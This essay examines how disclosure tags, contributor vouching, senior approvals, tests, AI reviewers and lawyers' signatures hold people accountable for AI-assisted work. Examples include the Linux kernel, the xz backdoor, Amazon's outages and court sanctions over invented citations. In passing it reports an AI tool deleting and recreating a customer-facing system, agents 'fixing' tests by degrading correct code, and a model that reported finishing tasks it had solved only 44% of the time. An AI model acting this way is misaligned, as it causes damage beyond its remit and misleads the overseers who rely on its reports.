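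Jeff Layton had already proposed removing the line in July. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that it was useful for many patches in his areas, because he then knew to review them as LLM output. If contributors lied when he asked, he added, "that's on them". Babka replied in a related thread that nobody could prove such a lie, and that it had probably happened already. One proposal had been to warn in the submission guide that failing to disclose "may impede the acceptance" of a patch. Corbet counted 706 tagged changes in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

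At the next Maintainers Summit, held in Prague on 8 October 2026, attendees decided to drop the tag. By then it appeared on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that 90% of contributors used LLMs. Some people had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but attendees suggested putting that in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

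Suppose half of all patches had AI help and a fifth of those carried the tag, which would give the observed 10%. An untagged patch would still have a 44% chance of being AI-assisted, so a maintainer would learn almost nothing from the missing tag. The tag also penalised honesty, since only people who used it invited extra scrutiny.

Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed to state its expectations about AI clearly, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds answered that by this logic developers should give up compilers and write in assembly language to prove they understood their programs. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that Kroah-Hartman had come to support removal, and that contributors' duties under the DCO would not change.

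Dropping the tag makes AI-assisted patches harder to trace. In 2025 Cook, Rostedt and Pinchart all wanted a permanent record so that developers could later find every patch from a particular tool, whether to look for a pattern of bugs or to deal with a copyright claim. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced them. The complaint is fair, but the tag would have been unreliable, because a search for AI-assisted patches would have missed those from contributors who didn't disclose their use of AI, and after July it couldn't have identified a particular model.

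Meanwhile the kernel has been adding checks. Under the current policy, an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug should try to reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and state plainly what it could not test. The assistant may not send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. Some maintainers also use several AI models to review each patch, with a budget for Meta's models, as Posch reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). Unlike the tag, these checks work whether or not the contributor is honest about using AI. The evidence from company code review is a better guide to how many defects reviewers catch.

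Other projects have different rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux that users compile themselves, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. The operating system NetBSD requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds LLM-generated code, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Like the tag, both rules are difficult to enforce because someone has to recognise which code is AI-generated.

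### Vouch

A project can also decide whose work it will look at. Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp and wrote the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for this in February 2026. By his description, quoted in *Vouch* (Willison, 2026), people can't contribute unless someone has vouched for them, and a project can "denounce" very bad users to block them.

The record is a plain text file that lists approved and blocked contributors. When someone opens a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, Vouch looks up their name and can close the request automatically if nobody has vouched for them. A maintainer vouches for or denounces a person by writing a comment or running a command. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, only people with write access to the project can do this, so newly approved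 contributors can't vouch for their friends. Each project decides what people must do to be vouched for. Hashimoto's own projects only require them to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute.

Projects can also import one another's lists, so a contributor whom one project trusts can skip the introduction at the next. This saves effort, but it repeats the problem of checkers with the same blind spots. If five projects import a name from the same list, the contributor appears to have five endorsements when only one maintainer made a judgment. A mistaken or spiteful denunciation can spread the same way, and the person denounced may have to argue their case with several projects that have never dealt with them.

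Hashimoto built Vouch because the effort of writing a change no longer filters out careless contributors. To submit a plausible change, a person once had to understand the code, and most people who didn't care gave up first. If a change took four hours to write and thirty minutes to review, a bad submission wasted far more of the contributor's time than the maintainer's. If an AI system can produce the change in two minutes, nearly all the wasted time is the maintainer's. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had this problem with security reports. They received seven within sixteen hours, and eventually stopped paying rewards for reports because so many were AI-generated junk.

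An introduction restores only a little of the lost effort, and an AI system can write one too. Vouch's main sanction is therefore denunciation, which works only if the person values the account they would lose, as someone with a ten-year history on GitHub does. Someone with a new account can simply open another, although they would need someone to vouch for them each time. That requirement should be enough to deter careless submissions in bulk, which is the problem Hashimoto set out to solve.

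Vouch can shut out newcomers. Open-source projects have long recruited from strangers who turned up with a small fix, and some of those people won't write an introduction first, whether from shyness, poor English or lack of time. The harm is small under Hashimoto's own rule, but it would be much greater at a project that vouched only for people its maintainers already knew, which the tool also permits. Neither Willison nor It's FOSS gives figures on how many projects use Vouch, how much junk it has stopped or how many useful contributors it has turned away. A project could find out by letting a random sample of unvouched pull requests through and counting how many deserved merging.

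### The xz backdoor

Both sign-offs and vouching assume that a contributor with a good record will keep behaving well. The best-known counterexample, which predates these arguments about AI, comes from XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools included in nearly every version of Linux. For years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone, unpaid. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022 several other accounts, which investigators later suspected were fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. He had told the list that mental health problems limited his time. By early 2023 Jia Tan was merging changes and publishing releases.

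In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked it during installation was in the downloadable release packages but not in the public code repository, where people would normally look for changes. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loaded part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those machines.

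Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring performance when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The bad releases had reached mostly test versions of Linux and few production systems.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The account had more than two years of good work behind it, so it would have qualified for a contributor list like Vouch's. According to Vouch's documentation, someone who talks their way onto the list still can't merge code because a reviewer must do that, but Jia Tan had become the reviewer.

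### What a sign-off could have done

A sign-off would not have stopped the attack. Jia Tan apparently wrote the code and could license it, so the DCO's statements about rights might have been true. The kernel's rule on names would not have helped either. The kernel used to require real names, but since 2023 it has required only a "known identity", and an account with two years of public work arguably has one. Even under the old rule, nobody checked identity documents. A sign-off also applies to a change in the repository, but the script that activated the backdoor was only in the release packages.

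Requiring a second maintainer's sign-off would have helped somewhat more, because the attacker would have needed another person to accept the disguised test files. But Collin was overworked and trusted his colleague, so he might well have signed. Nine days before Freund's announcement, still unaware that anything was wrong, he sent the kernel's developers a patch that would have listed Jia Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's own xz code.

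Once people knew that the account was hostile, the record did let them find the account's changes and examine them again. The kernel's sign-offs serve the same purpose. Even a pseudonym lets investigators list the suspect code, as long as the attacker used it consistently, even if there is nobody to punish.

Checking the release packages could have caught the activating script earlier. Anyone who built a package from the public repository and compared it with the one Jia Tan published would have found the extra code. They would still have had to notice which difference mattered, because release packages often contain some generated files that the repository lacks. Verifying the package's cryptographic signature would not have helped, because Jia Tan had signed it.

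The attack took more than two years of real work, and reputation is useful as a filter partly because building it takes so much effort. AI systems that write good patches reduce that effort. One person could now build up a helpful record under several names at once, and every patch in those records might be sound.

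## Amazon's senior approval rule and code review inside companies

Companies pay people to approve changes to their software and can fire them for doing it badly, whereas a kernel maintainer who accepts a bad patch mostly risks their reputation. A company should therefore get more from an approval than an open-source project gets from a sign-off. In March 2026, after a run of outages, newspapers reported that Amazon would require senior approval for AI-assisted code.

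### The outages and the reported rule

In December 2025, a service failed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. The Decoder (2026) relayed a report that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a system that customers used. Amazon blamed "user error" in setting access permissions and said the failure affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of its 39 regions. It still made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers.

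The retail website's problems in March were much worse. On 2 March the checkout showed wrong delivery times, and on 5 March shoppers couldn't complete purchases for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* repeats estimates of 120,000 lost orders for the first outage and 6.3 million for the second. Amazon blamed the six-hour outage on a faulty "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

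Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon had always had code review, but a separate approval for AI-assisted work was new.

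Amazon disputed nearly all of this. It said that only one of the outages involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that engineers working with AI tools faced new approval requirements.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The deleted passage concerned incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covered about a week of outages. AI-assisted changes also include more than AI-written code, such as a command that an AI tool recommended and an engineer typed in. Amazon also claimed that the cause of the one AI-related outage was "unrelated to AI", which is harder to accept because, by its own account, an engineer acted on an AI tool's mistake. Its better argument is that its systems should have contained the damage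 no matter who made the error.

### What became of the rule

Internal documents obtained by reporters describe a somewhat different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before release, according to NDTV, and their changes also had to pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction". The press accounts describe requirements for important systems, with no exemption for code that people wrote without AI.

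Amazon told both Fortune (2026) and Canadian Occupational Safety that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon probably did add approvals for a while, but for changes to critical systems, regardless of AI use or an engineer's rank. The rule in the headlines may never have been in force. Even so, Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary for business leaders, presents senior review of AI-assisted changes as Amazon's response and recommends it to other companies for critical work.

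If the 90-day reset began in March, it ended in June. That month Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued publicly against relying on human approval of what AI agents do. He said people asked to approve one action after another start well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* describes his alternative, "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, including an outage caused by a script that nobody approved. Each agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on behalf of a particular engineer.

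In October 2026, Terkowitz (2026) also told Amazon's engineers, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, to judge work by its long-term outcomes. He called counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, although he said they had so far correlated well with the results that matter.

### Two jobs in one approval

A senior engineer who approves a change is expected to inspect it, and also goes on record as the person to blame if it fails. The log shows the engineer's name whether they spent ten seconds or an hour on the review.

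Brandwine's scheme still holds a named person responsible but no longer requires anyone to inspect each action. This makes sense if the person who deploys an agent can limit what it may do, and Amazon does set limits on each agent's permissions. Without such control, the named person only takes the blame. IBM has made a similar complaint about putting humans in the loop, calling it "liability laundering".

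A senior approver might have prevented the wiki mistake, but only by inspecting the work. Someone who had worked on the system for years could have recognised that the advice was out of date, which the change itself did not show. This is the best argument for requiring a senior engineer instead of any second reader.

### What tests catch

Most companies run automated tests before anyone reads a change. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a bookshop's shipping calculator might check that sending three books to Lyon costs €6. A computer can run thousands of tests after every change, so they are very good at detecting when something that used to work has stopped working. But they miss whatever nobody thought to test. If no test covers addresses without a postcode, a change that breaks orders to those addresses will pass.

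In a property-based test, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every order, and the computer checks it on many random ones. Marc Brooker, a senior AWS engineer interviewed by SE Radio (2026), recommends writing an explicit specification first and using it to guide both the code and these tests, so that a team can rely less on reading code line by line. The rule still has to be right. For example, "Adding a book never makes shipping cheaper" is false if the shop offers free shipping on orders over €50.

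*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test in which developers planted 65 defects in copies of their scientific software and sent each copy through an automatic gate and then an AI reviewer. The gate stopped 18 defects and let 47 pass. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), researchers planted defects in 12 small programs, and all 12 passed automatic verification. The researchers had chosen defects that would pass, so the result shows that verification can miss defects but not how often it does.

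Tests are still much better evidence than an AI system's own report that it has finished. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all its runs, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

A maintainer may also refuse code that passes its tests, because it duplicates a function the project already has or makes the next change harder. In October 2026, Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison.

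Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard benchmark for AI coding, tested models' solutions to real problems from open-source projects. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a detail the task never mentioned. For example, if the task is to show an error when a file is missing, but the test checks for the exact words "File not found", a program that prints "No such file" fails. Inside a company, an engineer has to spend time on such a failure, and an AI agent may "fix" it by making good code worse.

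### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer is a model that receives a proposed change, usually with some of the surrounding code, and comments on it or rejects it. It can examine the fortieth change of the day as thoroughly as the first. It is weak at catching errors that nobody could recognise from the code alone.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows the difference on a small scale. Each experiment used five short functions, each with one planted bug. In the first, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year rule that mishandled centuries, and Claude found all five in every run. Later experiments used bugs that only someone familiar with the business would recognise, and gave the reviewer no description of what the function should do. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known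 rates. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a side issue about sorting and declared the function correct.

Using several models helped only partly. When the researchers gave such bugs to four models from three different families, five times each, detection rates still ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Five functions are too few to give a general detection rate, but the pattern makes sense. If a bank calculates interest in an unusual way and nobody has written that down, a model has no information showing that the usual way is wrong, though the bank's senior engineers may well know.

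The astrophysics developers also measured false alarms by mixing 69 sound changes in with the defects. The models they tried as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that had passed the gate, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. The developers chose the most sensitive model, which missed one defect and wrongly rejected 58% of the sound changes.

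The model identified the planted defect in 44 of its 46 correct rejections, so luck doesn't explain this result, even though a reviewer that rejects so much would catch many defects by chance. The high false-alarm rate was also tolerable in that project because another AI system wrote the code and could submit each change up to five times. A wrongful rejection used up one attempt and required one more automatic review. If a human engineer had to answer each rejection, the same reviewer could be unbearable.

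In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, a more cautious AI auditor found 10 of the 12 planted defects and accepted all 12 clean versions of the same programs. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

These figures all come from defects that researchers planted. Real defects include many that nobody would think to plant, so the rates are probably more useful for choosing a reviewer than for predicting how many bugs will reach customers.

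### What human readers catch

A human reviewer looks at the lines a change removes and adds, and can ask the author what the change is for. People are good at noticing when a change solves the wrong problem or conflicts with something they remember from elsewhere. In an experiment that Victor Basili and Richard Selby published in 1987, professional programmers who read code found more faults than those who tested it. However, the programs were short, and the programmers had set aside time to look for faults, whereas reviewers at work also have their own code to write.

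*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how human review changes as output grows. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits, so conditions for using them were unusually favourable.

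Developers reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers could not randomise who used AI, so they compared developers before and after they took up the tools, allowing for changes that affected the whole company each month. Their main estimate was a rise of 46%.

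Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
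| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers may still have read the code they silently approved, since a good change may need no comment and an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious ones. But if they had kept reading as carefully as before, their comments would probably have increased with the volume. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the new work got only what was left.

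### Why few reversions need not mean few defects

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly, whereas the company might have expected it to rise if weaker review were letting more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence that quality held up.

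A reversion requires somebody to notice a defect, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. Suppose 4% of changes are defective and the company finds and reverts half of those, or 2% of all changes. If the defect rate doubled to 8% and the company found and reverted only a quarter of the defects, the reversion rate would still be 2%. Reviewers with twice the load have less time to notice defects in earlier changes.

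Developers also often repair a bad change with a new one instead of undoing it, and AI tools make repairs easy. At the usage levels of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. If many repaired new ones, code quality declined even though the reversion rate stayed flat.

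The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the damage grows. Reversions per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose faster, so the percentage fell even though developers were undoing more changes each month. Customers are affected by the number of failures, not the percentage. Some bad code also never fails visibly but makes every later change take longer.

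The company's target counted merged pull requests, so one approved without comment counted the same as one reviewed carefully.

### Forty changes a day

Suppose a team with AI tools produces 40 changes a day, and a senior engineer needs 20 minutes to read one properly. Reading them all would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. Reviewing each change twice, as in Amazon's reset, would take nearly 27 hours.

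Suppose a senior engineer has to approve or reject 40 changes a day, including any there is no time to read properly, and 5% of them, or two a day, are defective. An engineer with other duties might have three hours a day for this, enough to read nine changes properly. Suppose a proper reading catches 60% of defects. Skimming all 40 changes would leave four and a half minutes for each and might catch 15%.

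| What the approver does | Defects caught per day | Defects approved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 40 properly (over 13 hours) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Skims all 40 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Reads nine at random and signs the rest unread | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Reads the nine riskiest and signs the rest unread | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The last row assumes that the nine riskiest changes contain half of the defects, which is plausible if the approver can tell a change to the payment system from a change to a help page. Choosing the riskiest changes doubles the number of defects the approver catches in the same three hours. Even so, about 350 defects a year (1.4 a day over 250 working days) would ship with the approver's sign-off, most of them in changes the approver had never read.

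The four rows look almost the same in the approval log. Every change has a senior engineer's decision beside it, so a manager who looks only at the log will believe that the rule is working. As the number of changes grows, the log still records who approved each one, but the engineer has less time to inspect it. Developers in He and colleagues' study roughly doubled their output. If this team did the same, reaching 80 changes, a skim would last just over two minutes.

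An AI reviewer can help with the queue, but how much depends on how many false alarms it raises. The sensitive model from the astrophysics project would probably flag both defective changes, along with about 22 of the 38 sound ones. Reading those 24 would take the senior engineer eight hours, which is less than 13 but still far more than three. The arrangement works much better if the AI system that wrote the changes has to answer the objections first, and the engineer sees only those still in dispute. Jarmak adds that a review counts as a gate only if a rejection stops the change.

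The company could hire more approvers or stop requiring a signature on every change. If each approver spends three hours a day on reviews, 40 changes a day need five people, and 80 need nine. If low-risk changes may instead go out after only tests and AI review, the senior engineer signs only the nine they have read, and each signature again means that someone inspected the change. Someone must still be responsible for the other 31, and the natural choice is whoever set the policy that let them through, since that person can change it.

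A company needs more than a sample of past changes to learn whether its approvals catch defects. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one of them moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The company can get a usable detection rate much faster by planting known defects in the queue and removing them before release. This also works with human approvers, who would have to be told that some of the changes they sign are fake.

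## Lawyers' signatures and invented citations in court filings

Since 2023, courts have caught hundreds of lawyers filing hallucinated citations, which here are AI-generated references to court decisions that don't exist or don't say what the filing claims. American judges must often follow earlier decisions, so citing an invented one in effect invents law. An engineer who approves a faulty code change may face only an awkward meeting, but a lawyer who signs a faulty court filing can lose the right to practise. The lawyer also has an opponent who gains by finding the fault and a judge who can punish it. If accountability binding alone can keep AI errors out of people's work, it should do so in court.

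### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a signature means in US federal civil cases. According to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, at least one lawyer must sign each filing, and people without a lawyer sign their own. The signer certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. This certification covers only what the signer knows and believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

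The signature requirement is therefore a negligence rule, in the terms used earlier. By signing, a lawyer vouches for having made an inquiry but doesn't guarantee that the argument is right. A lawyer who reads a decision carefully but misunderstands it has probably complied. One who never opens it hasn't made the inquiry, even if the citation is perfect.

Under an older version of Rule 11, signing a paper certified that the signer had read it. The drafters dropped this as unnecessary, explaining in notes reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 11* that the remaining duties "obviously require" someone to read a paper before filing it. Clients who sign have the same duty. In *Business Guides* (1991), the Supreme Court held that Rule 11 applied to a company whose president had signed an application without a reasonable inquiry.

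### Mata v. Avianca

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations, describes the first famous failure, from 2023. A man was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. His lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT. The brief they filed cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One lawyer had done the research, and a colleague who was admitted to practise in that court signed the brief without looking up the cases.

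When Avianca and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and every real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

The story spread around the world. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that it would keep lawyers from making similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post about the database, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

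### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin excludes mere accusations, apart from a few judgment calls. An entry may record a fine, a warning or no penalty.

On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the records two days later and found that 885 of the American decisions involved people representing themselves. There were 4 decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point. The worldwide total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

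We can't tell from these counts how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Suppose lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and courts found invented citations in 200 of them. If lawyers filed 300,000 the next year and courts found 360, the count would rise by 80% while the rate fell from 0.2% to 0.12%. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, gives a rough total of 40 million US cases since the start of 2023, which works out to one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But many of those cases involved no AI, and the count includes only hallucinations that somebody caught.

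So the rise may simply reflect growing AI use, and sanctions may be preventing many errors that nobody can count. There is good evidence that people without lawyers are using AI more. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal civil filings, finds that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.3% before generative AI became widely available to 16.9% afterwards. In the two case categories it studied most closely, about 14% of these plaintiffs' freely written complaints showed signs of AI drafting beyond what the same test flagged in older complaints. The flagged complaints also contained more citations, which gives AI more chances to invent one.

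Growth in lawyers' use of AI is harder to measure, but it would have to be enormous to explain a fifteenfold rise in one year. Some of that rise probably comes from the database's starting date, since Charlotin had to find the 2024 decisions after the fact. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented citations.

The worldwide count began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Gubailovsky's Russian-language *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models hardly ever invent references to research papers.

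The counts for recent quarters are also incomplete. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, 944 of the decisions in November's total date from before 2026. The database had only 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In that case, Charlotin found about a quarter of the older decisions after 2025 had ended. A similar delay could account for the whole decline up to September, but probably not for the much steeper drop since.

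### How courts divide the blame

Several people often work on a filing before one of them signs it. In January 2026 a partner at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger signed a brief for Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has its own version of Rule 11. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and never verified the cases himself.

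Five days after the partner filed the brief, the other side reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the partner filed a correction that removed the quotation marks around false statements but kept the statements. The corrected brief still cited a real decision to support the claim that people who manage a company on others' behalf usually have a financial stake in it. That decision was about using company money for personal benefit and contained no such claim.

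The partner attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review, and later complained that his opponents should have spoken to him before telling the court. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) rejected both points in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. She wrote that a lawyer can't hand the duty of inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program, and that false citations leave the two sides with "nothing to negotiate".

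In November Will ordered the partner to pay $2,500 out of his own pocket. Her court's rule makes a firm jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances, which she found here because the firm had a written AI policy and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The decision gives firms a good reason to adopt policies and train people. It also leaves a firm with less to lose when a partner ignores the policy, although the firm has more money than the partner and more control over how its lawyers check their work.

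Courts often require lawyers from elsewhere to work with a local lawyer, who vouches for their filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal judge in Delaware found three lawyers, including the local counsel, in violation of professional conduct rules over AI citation errors in a brief, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

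Leniency of this kind encourages lawyers to own up quickly. But local counsel should refuse to sign a brief that arrives too late to read, and they have less reason to refuse if they expect leniency. The finding of a violation is still a penalty, since a lawyer may have to disclose it for years.

In a Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides filed false citations, and a federal judge removed four of the lawyers, according to a headline collected by Currier (2026). Lawyers who haven't checked their own citations are unlikely to check the other side's, so opponents may be least useful as checkers when careless AI use is most common. Currier also quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot their opponents' fake citations. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or other relief to lawyers who had not pointed out the fakes.

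The Ohio Supreme Court imposed a much heavier penalty on 24 November 2026, indefinitely suspending a Cleveland lawyer. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city. The city reported them about two weeks later. A federal judge told her to produce the four cases or explain why she couldn't, and she responded with 1,395 pages of other decisions. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing.

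The judge ordered her to pay $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month, but by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026 she had paid nothing. She also owed $625,000 to former clients who had won a malpractice case against her. A further fine could hardly have influenced someone so deeply in debt, but the state could still take away her right to practise. The suspension was also for neglect and false statements in other matters, so it doesn't show what penalty an otherwise careful lawyer would get for four invented citations.

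### What the penalties punish

Penalties for lawyers range from a reminder to a suspension. The examples below come from Vaquill, Bloomberg Government and UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

| Case | Consequence | What the court considered |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy appeal, Seventh Circuit | A reminder to take care | A dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of errors |
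| Fletcher v. Experian, Fifth Circuit | $2,500 | A more forthcoming lawyer would probably have paid less |
| Lnu v. Blanche, Ninth Circuit | $2,500 per lawyer and a six-month suspension from that court | The lawyers did not disclose their AI use when they corrected the filing |
| An Illinois law firm and one of its partners | $59,500 in total | The money went to the opposing firm that found the fake citations |
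| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, Oregon | $110,204 in penalties and fees | Someone deleted the fake cases but left their statements of law in the filing |

The large sums are unusual. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction.

In several of these cases, the judge cared as much about what the lawyer did after someone spotted the error as about the failure to check. This makes sense because a court needs to find out quickly what it can trust. But it weakens deterrence, because a lawyer who plans to apologise at once can expect a mild penalty for filing an unchecked brief.

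Fee awards are more useful because they pay the person who does the checking. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that made lawyers and their firms pay for the hours their opponents had spent identifying fabricated citations. In another case, a plaintiff's lawyer recovered costs for dealing with citation errors in the defendant's motion. An opponent who expects to recover those costs has more reason to look up every case. Fee awards don't help when the opponent can't afford a lawyer or never appears, because the judge then has to find the errors alone.

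Judges, as the last check, can also miss AI errors. Bloomberg Government reports that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee publicly criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings caused by AI hallucinations.

### Why the threat doesn't stop everyone

Suppose a lawyer saves an hour, worth $300, by filing a brief unchecked, and one in twenty unchecked briefs contains an invented case. Even if the court caught every one and imposed the median payment of $3,000, the expected cost per brief would be $150. If only about a quarter of the lawyers caught had to pay, as in the database, it would be about $40. For most lawyers, the embarrassment and possible loss of clients must matter far more than the payment.

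False citations don't always hurt the client's case. In the Delaware fee dispute, the side with the false citations won. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin as saying that some lawyers' credibility is "in tatters", yet they win because they were right on the merits. In one case AFP reports, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

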